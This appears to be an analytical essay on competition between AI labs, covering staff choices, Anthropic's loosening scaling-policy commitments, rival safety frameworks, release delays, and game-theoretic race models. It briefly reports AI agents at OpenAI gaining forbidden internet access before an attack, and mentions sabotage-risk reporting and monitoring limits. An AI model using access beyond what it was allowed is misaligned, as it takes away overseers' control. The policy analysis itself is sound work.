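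Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not deeply taken in what was at stake, whereas Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the pressure would eventually make it cut corners. If he is right, people who join a lab because it is careful can't assume it will still be careful when it leads. In February 2026, Anthropic had already attached conditions to its promise to pause dangerous development.

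Every lab can make the same argument for itself. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. If every lab thinks it is the most careful, all but one of them are wrong. A lab only has to be more careful than whoever would take its place, but it judges this for itself, and its investors and staff profit if it decides that it is. Coxon said that there sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pressing ahead.

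A lab can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make it stop. *Core views* partly sets out such conditions. It says Anthropic would gather the evidence and raise the alarm if safety turned out to be unsolvable, and might instead put its efforts into safety research and halting AI progress if safety looked nearly unsolvable. It also warns that the signs could be hard to spot, so Anthropic should act as though it may be in such a situation until it has enough evidence that it is not. Three years later, Hubinger said the company was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence. That does not prove the problem unsolvable, but it also does not provide the evidence Anthropic said it needed to rule out such a situation.

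### Safety research without a frontier lab

Anthropic gives four reasons for doing safety research on large models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers need to see how methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to produce convincing evidence. *The Checklist*, an essay written from inside Anthropic, concludes that a failed training run or a shortage of computing power would also hold back the company's safety work.

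These are good reasons for researchers to have access to strong models, but weaker reasons to build them. Outsiders can freely study open-weight models, which are only months behind the best closed ones. They can't see a lab's unreleased models or how it trained them unless the lab gives them access, as OpenAI did when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack. These reasons therefore support working at a lab near the frontier or having an access agreement with one, but they don't require anyone to be first.

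Influence over the rules is harder to measure. Supporters hope that other labs will copy a careful lab's safety policies, but Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, points out that rival labs could also adopt similar policies because regulators put pressure on all of them. Dubach's clearer example of influence is Anthropic's refusal to relax its restrictions on military use, which led to a contracting dispute with the US government and a court fight. A lab can refuse a government only if it has something the government wants. But lobbying can also work against safety. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, noted that technology companies have often paid lobbyists to argue against their own public message (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

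### Grace's case for slowing down

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people worried about AI had dismissed the obvious option of slowing it down with very little thought. They were willing to try to design a superintelligence that would never go wrong, yet thought persuading people not to build one was absurdly ambitious.

She uses three games to question whether AI is an arms race. In each, two players choose whether to build, and a player who builds gives up 1 point. In the arms race, a player who builds alone also takes 10 points from the other. In the "suicide race", both players lose 10 points if either builds. The third game has a 50% chance of that disaster and otherwise works like the arms race. The table shows one player's average result.

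| | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the other builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| 50% chance of disaster | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

Whatever the other player does, building is the better choice in the arms race and the worse choice in the suicide race. The third game is an assurance game because each player does best by doing what the other does.

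For a chance of disaster p, the same rules give a player who builds alone 9 − 20p, compared with 0 for holding back, so building alone is worthwhile only if p is below 45%. If the rival builds, the player gets −1 − 10p for building and −10 for holding back, so building is worthwhile as long as p is below 90%.

Grace stresses that she made up the numbers, under which losing to a rival is no better than extinction. If extinction lost a player 100 points instead of 10, building alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%, which is below Hubinger's estimate. But a player whose rival was building would still do better by building too, at any risk up to 90%, because in this game one builder is enough for disaster. So someone who accepts Grace's argument can still think a lab should race against rivals who won't stop.

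Another of Grace's models also challenges that conclusion. In it, a lab divides its effort between safety and capability, while its rival works only on capability. An unsafe system has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. If the lab moves from no safety work to complete safety, its chance of being first falls from 50% to zero, but half of its safety work also benefits the rival. The lab does best by going as slowly as possible, although Grace thinks most people would expect racing to be the right choice. It is certain to lose, but it gets the winner halfway to full safety, which is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe system. If the rival ignored the safety research, giving up the race would achieve nothing.

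She also thinks people overestimate how strongly profit drives technology. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Human cloning has hardly been pursued anywhere, even without a treaty against it. These cases show that societies can leave valuable technologies alone for decades, but they are weaker evidence that companies would do so after committing trillions of dollars, as AI companies are doing.

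Grace herself lists several serious replies to her argument. Safety research may be most productive just before dangerous systems arrive, in which case a lab that can delay only briefly should wait until then to do it. Slowing progress now may also let unused computing power build up and cause a sudden jump later. She calls such arguments plausible but unproven. She is more sceptical of people who work on capabilities to have influence at the decisive moment. If nobody knows how to give a powerful system acceptable values, the good intentions of whoever turns it on will matter little. But she writes that she would "still pay a lot to be in the room to try".

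### "They could just stop"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the AI employees' statement of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. An obvious objection is that people who run AI companies and want a slower race could just stop.

Part of the reply is that the statement asks the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown, not to start one, so researchers can consistently sign it without thinking that a slowdown should begin now. The other part is that stopping alone would not work. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the labs must coordinate because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". His colleague Geoff Penington mentioned antitrust law as an obstacle to coordination.

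Gao's point is about what the labs are willing to do, and their unwillingness is exactly what the critics complain about. Judging by Gan's model, both sides are partly right. A lab that halts alone in the model achieves only about a quarter of what a joint halt would, but halting alone isn't futile, and the main reason not to do it is what the lab itself would lose.

Labs can also slow down without stopping. thezvi, who supports the statement, thinks every lab should spend much more on alignment for its own benefit, even if that slows capability research a little. In early September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Wanting a common rule doesn't explain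 the decision to begin that training.

The objection is much weaker against an ordinary employee, who cannot stop a company and can only stop working for it.

### Refusing work or delaying a release

Whether one person's refusal matters depends on how easily the lab can replace them. Suppose a researcher leaves, the post stays empty for three months, and the replacement is 95% as productive. Over three years the lab loses less than five months of one person's work. Likewise, if somebody almost as good would have taken a safety researcher's job, the researcher contributes only the difference by staying.

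The case for staying also depends on the job. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so his refusal took effort away from making models more capable. When a safety researcher quits in protest, the lab loses safety work and may not release its next model any later. The case for staying is therefore stronger for people whose work the lab would otherwise neglect than for those who make models more powerful.

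A capability researcher can ask to move to safety work and keep both salary and access. Some feel conflicted about their work but don't act on it. Penington wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now "kind of" wished they were harder.

To delay a release, a researcher inside a company needs authority or a manager who listens. An OpenAI team noticed its agents' forbidden internet access weeks before the Hugging Face attack but did not prevent the attack. In October, *New York* magazine published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Huxiu relayed complaints from former staff that leaders listened earnestly, promised change and then did not act. Even a successful delay may not slow research on the next model.

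### Speaking out

Hubinger and Marks spoke publicly without resigning. Marks said he was writing in a personal capacity, and added that employees worried more the more senior they were. Such statements are credible because the speaker knows the work and has a financial reason to keep quiet. But both men gave opinions about AI risk in general, and sharing a company's internal information is much riskier for an employee.

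OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). The company said they had broken its procedures for handling sensitive information (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). The researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In the first days after the dismissals, OpenAI did not say what the information was, so outsiders could not judge whether it revealed a danger.

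In 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Confidentiality has legitimate purposes, since a leak can help rivals or criminals, but it also prevents employees from proving their most specific warnings, so the public mostly hears the general ones.

### Resigning

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, to which the company had pledged 20% of its computing power. Both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team, according to The Next Web. Miles Brundage resigned that October, and OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team he had led. These resignations informed the public, but the company ended up with fewer dedicated safety teams. OpenAI may have moved some of the work elsewhere,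 so the closures do not measure how much safety research it lost.

Some researchers who leave a lab join a competitor. Leike went to Anthropic, and so did Andrea Vallone, who had led research on how ChatGPT responds to users in mental distress (TechBriefly, 2026). Such moves can strengthen a more careful lab, but they also help it compete.

Coxon had taken that route himself, moving from OpenAI to Anthropic because he thought it took safety more seriously. After four months, he left the industry. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said that the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure, though he did not call it fake, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. He called for American labs to agree on a pace for developing capabilities and, if necessary, to stop improving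 them for a time. He also urged other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

By leaving, he gave up Anthropic shares that would have started to vest, or become his to keep, two months later. The company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. His warning is therefore hard to dismiss as marketing for Anthropic, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Other leavers have faced a different financial pressure. Huxiu reports that companies may let departing staff keep vested shares only if they sign a promise not to criticise the company.

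Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026), which complained that such warnings leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge of attention to AI risk in the following week, which grew when the heads of frontier labs called for a slowdown. It is uncertain how much of this Coxon caused, because the Hugging Face attack, the employees' statement and Pachocki's essay had all come first. He probably did more for public debate by leaving than he could have by refusing a project, but there is no sign that his departure itself delayed a model.

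### Organising colleagues

Researchers have more power over a lab when they act together, because it cannot quickly replace hundreds of them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's dismissed chief executive, returned in 2023 after staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. The staff used their power to restore a leader rather than to slow the company down, and many had shares whose value depended on the outcome.

Signing the 2026 statement required less commitment. Signatories gave up little, and the text did not commit them to refuse work if governments ignored it. By one count that thezvi reproduces, they made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's combined. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and include many people who do not build models, so support among researchers was probably higher.

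Grace suggests helping researchers who think their work could kill everyone coordinate so that they all stop at the same time. They could sign a promise to stop that would take effect only when, for example, a third of the pretraining staff at every leading lab had signed. Nobody would have to give up a salary first, and no lab would lose its researchers while its rivals kept theirs. The promise would be hard to enforce, because signatories could still change their minds once the condition was met.

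## What AI companies promised, and what they did under competition

Companies can also promise restraint on the condition that others show it too. The leading labs have published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards their models need at each level of capability, and some of those safeguards now depend on what rivals do. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and rivals' conduct played little part in it then.

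### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models that existed at the time. Level 3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build stronger models sooner than it could put the matching safeguards in place.

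Anthropic planned to test its models for danger every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. The tests were meant to give a warning while danger was still a sixfold increase away, so that a model could not become dangerous between two tests. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

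In a footnote, Anthropic said it would measure its models' danger against a world without other companies' language models. If a rival's model posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." Anthropic might loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, and only after consulting governments.

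In its statement *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for such policies. It called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its own policy, and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

### How the promise loosened

The second version, in October 2024, doubled the time between regular tests to six months. Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated the Level 3 safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that Level 3 security had to withstand. It reasoned that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people tricking the model into helping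 them, not from theft by a few employees.

Another change, unlike these, did mention rivals. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces how the narrow emergency exception became a general one in the second version of the policy. By May 2025, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic argued that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

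| Version | If safeguards are not ready | If a rival lacks safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause training or delay release | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Use temporary measures; if they fail, withdraw the model or delete it, and pause training of equally strong ones | Anthropic may lower its own requirements |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | No general promise to pause | Most of the stronger safeguards become recommendations to the whole industry |

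### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4, from July, was still the current one on 2 December, according to Anthropic (2026).

The stated reason is a collective-action problem, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves everyone worse off. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

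Premise 6 holds that caution by one developer may make nobody safer, but Anthropic goes further and argues that it could make the world less safe. The existence of careless rivals isn't enough to establish this, because in Gan's model one lab that slows alone still achieves more than a quarter of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound everyone. A pause does net harm only if it makes the careful lab lose research and influence worth more than that benefit.

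The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic remains firmly committed to its existing Level 3 protections. It had also planned to reach, on its own, security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing a model, but now lists this as a recommendation for the industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them, but now it starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

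In return, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. If it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must also compare itself with those competitors, and the report needs approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern the company.

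### Three scenarios involving rivals

In an appendix, Anthropic makes three "competitor-contingent commitments," which apply only if rivals are behind or take comparable precautions. Two of them concern "highly capable" models. Anthropic will count a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automated research has doubled the pace of AI progress.

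| Situation | What Anthropic must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release until it can | Whether the argument is strong enough, and when its lead has ceased to be significant, which ends the obligation |
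| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it does | How well protected the competitors are, and whether it matches them |
| There is strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Whether the cost is comparable, and whether to delay anything |

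In the first scenario, Anthropic would act like the cautious leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model, who gets ahead and then waits. But Anthropic may never have much of a lead. CA23, a pseudonymous critic, expects the lead to be less than a month (CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*).

Anthropic's rule for the second scenario has the structure of an assurance game. It obliges Anthropic to hold back only if everyone else does, so a single competitor with poor protection cancels the obligation.

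That leaves a large gap in the case that most worries people who study races, where several labs are nearly level and one of them is careless. Neither of the first two promises applies there, so the policy doesn't require Anthropic to pause. Anthropic must still publish its reasoning and keep its existing protections, and it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover. In April 2026 it added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic (2026)).

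What Anthropic must do when it is uncertain has also changed. The earlier versions required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Under the first two scenarios, Anthropic has no duty to delay if it cannot tell what its rivals are doing. Clear evidence about rivals' strongest internal models will often be missing, because labs keep those models secret. Embedded inspectors or shared test results could provide that evidence, which would make the promises considerably stronger even if their wording stayed the same.

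### The race to the top

Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how this works in hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

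The company published its own assessment when it rewrote the policy. Anthropic (2026) counts three successes:

- The policy pushed its own staff to build better safeguards, such as filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons.
- The Level 3 safeguards turned out to be feasible, at a reasonable cost to the company.
- Others copied the approach. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union began to require developers to publish one.

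Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed.

Anthropic had also expected that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant it could no longer argue that the risk was low but didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end. Governments also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. The highest level of security Anthropic had in mind was "currently not possible", according to a RAND report it cites.

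The successes are real, but they mostly involved inexpensive measures. Publishing a framework costs a company little, and companies could afford even the filters. Binding promises to stop did not spread. The hiring mechanism has a similar limit, because candidates can reward a practice they have heard of, but few are likely to choose an employer for a security measure that delays its products by a year. The third scenario in the appendix also limits adoption by cost, since Anthropic promises to copy a rival's better safeguard only if it costs no more than it cost the rival.

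Amodei concedes a "real tension" in the race to the top: it works better for a company that is ahead, but being ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this makes the strategy a bad tradeoff. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safeguards, and that the safeguards at the "top" are still woefully inadequate. Mowshowitz also worries that job candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead its rivals about what matters to recruits. CA23, who thinks the company's strategy is deeply flawed, still says Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

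### Was it a broken promise?

Critics say that Anthropic promised to stop if it could not make its models safe, won trust and staff with that promise, and dropped it when it might have begun to matter. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed the rewriting of that promise among nine actions that he thought were hard to reconcile with the company's professed caution. The list also included its $500 billion of deals for computing power and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

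Defenders reply that the policy was never fixed. Anthropic said from the start that it would revise it, and the policy had included an escape clause about rivals since 2024. This defense is only partly convincing, because Anthropic also told readers of the first version to expect mostly incremental updates, and removing the central commitment was not incremental. Williams and Freund, who are fairly sympathetic to the change, say that Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and did not correct people who took it that way.

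A better defence is that a company has a reason not to declare a model dangerous if it must then take very burdensome measures. Williams and Freund report this as the reasoning behind the rewrite at Anthropic, which was led by Holden Karnofsky, who had once argued for building AI as a tool. Events that February fit this account. On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, one of the policy's thresholds, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and subjective. Two weeks later the new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one. A critic could say instead that Anthropic moved the threshold just before crossing it. To its credit, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, without waiting to settle whether the policy required one.

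Amodei defends the rewrite as necessary for flexibility. He also answered Calvin with a list of costly choices Anthropic had made for safety, including its biological filters, the delay of Mythos and its dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices cost the company a good deal, but suspects that other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

Williams and Freund write that Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when the time came, kept it and then used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They first reacted badly to the change but came to prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still think dropping the promise gave something up, because a company that stopped despite great harm to its own business would have sent a credible signal of danger. A report that finds the risk unacceptable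 while justifying a release will not get the same reaction.

Anthropic withdrew the promise before the conditions for keeping it had clearly arisen, and it followed its published procedure in doing so. This is different from secretly violating the promise, but the difference matters less to rivals. In the race models, unilateral restraint influences others only if they expect it to last, and a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes burdensome gives them little reason to expect that.

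The replacement goals are easier to check, though Anthropic still grades them itself. One target, set for January 2027, was for its automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that the system had met this target (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*).

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind reserved the right to do

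OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. The framework distinguishes High capability, which needs safeguards before release, from Critical capability, which also needs them during development. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements for that kind of danger. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

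The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. The company reasons that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every relevant developer adopts them. Security against theft is an example, because a thief who can't steal one lab's model can steal another's. Google DeepMind therefore presents these safeguards as recommendations to the industry, and says that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do.

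| | What triggers the clause | What the company may do | Limits on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | No trigger needed: stronger safeguards are conditional from the start | Proceed without them | Published reasoning; board and trust approval if rivals' risks are a major reason |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival's dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Lower its requirements in that area | Public notice, no meaningful rise in overall risk, and stronger safeguards than the rival |
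| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers not adopting similar measures | Not adopt them either | No set procedure |

OpenAI's clause has the firmest lower limit, but it depends on the least careful company. Suppose OpenAI and two other labs with the same clause all had safeguards that scored 8 out of 10. If a fourth developer released a dangerous model with safeguards that scored 2, each of the three could drop to 3 and still be more careful than that rival. The requirement not to raise the overall risk ought to prevent this, but each lab would judge that for itself and could argue that its drop added little to a danger that already existed.

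By the end of 2026, all three companies therefore had some freedom to do less if others did less. Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic's rewrite would encourage other companies to weaken their commitments without adding its new disclosures. The idea of allowing a company to do less if others did was already spreading before the rewrite, so Anthropic was partly joining a trend.

### The chatbot of 2022

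Written policies show only what a company intends, but Anthropic has held back often enough to allow a rough check on what a company gives up by doing so. It first delayed a release before it had a policy. It had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023, somewhat less than a year later.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within about two months the chatbot had an estimated 100 million users. Google hurried to announce a competitor, Bard, in February 2023. Anthropic's restraint had therefore delayed the public chatbot race by perhaps half a year at most, because a single rival's release was enough to start it.

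The delay probably hurt Anthropic's business a lot. ChatGPT became the product that most people associated with AI, and in 2025 OpenAI still expected several times Anthropic's revenue. The delay doesn't explain the whole gap, since OpenAI already had a well-known model, GPT-3, and Microsoft's backing. OpenAI also spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it on the same day as Claude, so an earlier Claude might have led the market for a while without being the strongest model in existence.

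In this case a rival overtook Anthropic, the company that held back, and stayed ahead commercially for more than three years. But Anthropic had the higher revenue by the end of 2026.

### Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release because the model was good at exploiting security flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers learned to find them. Anthropic set no date for releasing that version to everyone.

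This was a narrower sacrifice than the one in 2022. Anthropic and some outside organisations could use the model, and the announcement advertised how capable the company's models were. Anthropic gave up the revenue from ordinary customers, an amount nobody outside the company can calculate.

Rivals kept working on the same abilities, and by October the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could also produce working attacks. The delay therefore gave defenders some extra months but no lasting protection. If Anthropic lost any ground to rivals because of Mythos, the loss is too small to see from outside, since in October its best public model was still level with those of OpenAI and Google.

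### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the third case, the pressure came from a customer and concerned how a model could be used. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

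On 27 February, three days after Anthropic published its rewritten policy, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic sued in March and won an early ruling in one court, but another court declined to suspend the designation while the case continued.

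Of all these cases, this one comes closest to premise 4, because a rival, OpenAI, took the lost business on the same day. But OpenAI said that its contract contained limits similar to Anthropic's, and after public criticism it added more explicit wording against domestic surveillance. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have made OpenAI less willing to accept weaker limits, which is roughly what we would expect in a race to the top. How much the wording restrains the Pentagon depends on how its own lawyers interpret it.

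Anthropic told the court that the blacklisting might cost it billions of dollars in 2026, but its revenue passed OpenAI's that year. It lost ground in military work, which was a small part of its business. A developer that depended on government contracts would have lost more by refusing.

### Six weeks in November

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced another delay. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. The delay gave researchers six more weeks, and Amodei said it could last longer if he was not satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

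Amodei described such steps as voluntary and unilateral. That somewhat supports those who defended the rewrite, because the company still held a model back nine months after dropping its general promise to pause. But it also chose how long to delay and what standard had to be met before the delay ended, so rivals and the public must rely on its word about when the safeguards are good enough.

At the start of December, the best open-weight model trailed the closed ones by 93 days, and six weeks is a little under half of that. It is too early to know whether anyone will use the time to overtake. The existing models stay on sale, so the immediate cost is only the extra revenue the new ones would have earned.

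The limits on internal use could put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage than its earlier sales delays. It delayed sales in 2022 and again with Mythos, but its researchers kept working on the next model. This time it restricted a tool that those researchers use, and according to Johnson it will also experiment with waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train its successors. That wait is short, but it delays research itself, and a lab should expect this kind of restraint to set it back the most.

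## Competition between the United States and China

A company that wants to slow down can ask its government to impose the same limit on its rivals, but the American and Chinese governments have no higher authority to ask. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that regulation can sometimes stop rivals from undercutting one another on safety, but that this is hard to achieve across national borders.

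Losing may also harm a state far more than a company. Google fell behind in AI and recovered, but a government may fear that a rival with superintelligence could disarm and permanently dominate it. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. In the race models' terms, enmity between states can be close to 1.

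A government can also override a company's decision about how careful to be, by demanding either less caution or more. In February 2026 the Trump administration punished Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on military use. In June it banned two of the company's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that the administration had to use export-control law because the United States had no safety law specific to AI.

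### When a state gambles on technology it barely understands

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite all the hydrogen in the oceans. His calculations were wrong, but physicists still worried about a catastrophe until the first test in July 1945. The United States had built the bomb partly because it feared Germany would build one, and it went ahead with the test two months after Germany surrendered. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses this case to introduce a model of when states take such risks.

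Two states race to use a technology that would give the winner a decisive military or political advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, a state has some chance of moving up a level, and it can either wait or try to use the technology at any capability level up to its own knowledge level. An attempt can win the race, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risking a disaster.

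Below level 3, a state faces a trade-off between performance and safety, because the most capable AI system it can build is the most likely to win but also the one it understands least. Stafford and colleagues give the example of President Eisenhower, who let American commanders in Europe respond to a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons without asking him first. This made a quick response more certain but also increased the risk of accidental war.

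The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity. A disaster gives both −1. Enmity is always below 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, and both learn so slowly that neither will move up before the race ends. The leader uses the less capable version, which it understands well. Each attempt has a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of disaster. The laggard can build only that version, and understands it badly, so each of its attempts has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster. (The 1% and 11% are values that Stafford and colleagues use. The others are chosen to fit their assumptions.)

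If the laggard waits, the leader's attempts eventually settle the race, with a 1 in 14 chance of disaster. If the laggard gambles by making its own attempts, each state is equally likely to settle the race, and the chance of disaster is 11 in 14 when the laggard does. At enmity 0.7, the laggard waits, because the expected value of waiting is −0.72 and that of gambling is −0.75. At enmity 0.8, it gambles, because waiting has an expected value of −0.81 and gambling −0.80.

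| Chance of disaster | Enmity 0.7 | Enmity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard one level behind | 7% | 43% |
| Laggard has caught up | 7% | 7% |

The side that is behind gains almost nothing by taking more risk, yet doing so makes a disaster six times as likely. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance far more safely, so it becomes careful.

This pattern requires high enmity and a laggard with a real chance of winning. A laggard that is too far behind gives up, and overall risk is then often at its lowest. With moderate enmity, the race tends to become more dangerous as the laggard catches up, because a state that had been waiting starts making attempts. A leader may also take more risk when it faces a reckless laggard, since winning quickly would end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. The leader is more willing to wait if it expects the laggard to be careful after catching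 up.

In the model, safety research can also backfire. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states use their most capable versions whenever the risk of disaster from each attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the laggard waits, and above 20% the leader waits too. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to use a technology they had not been using, and total risk would rise. When enmity is high, states are more likely to be using their riskiest versions already, so making those versions safer is more likely to help.

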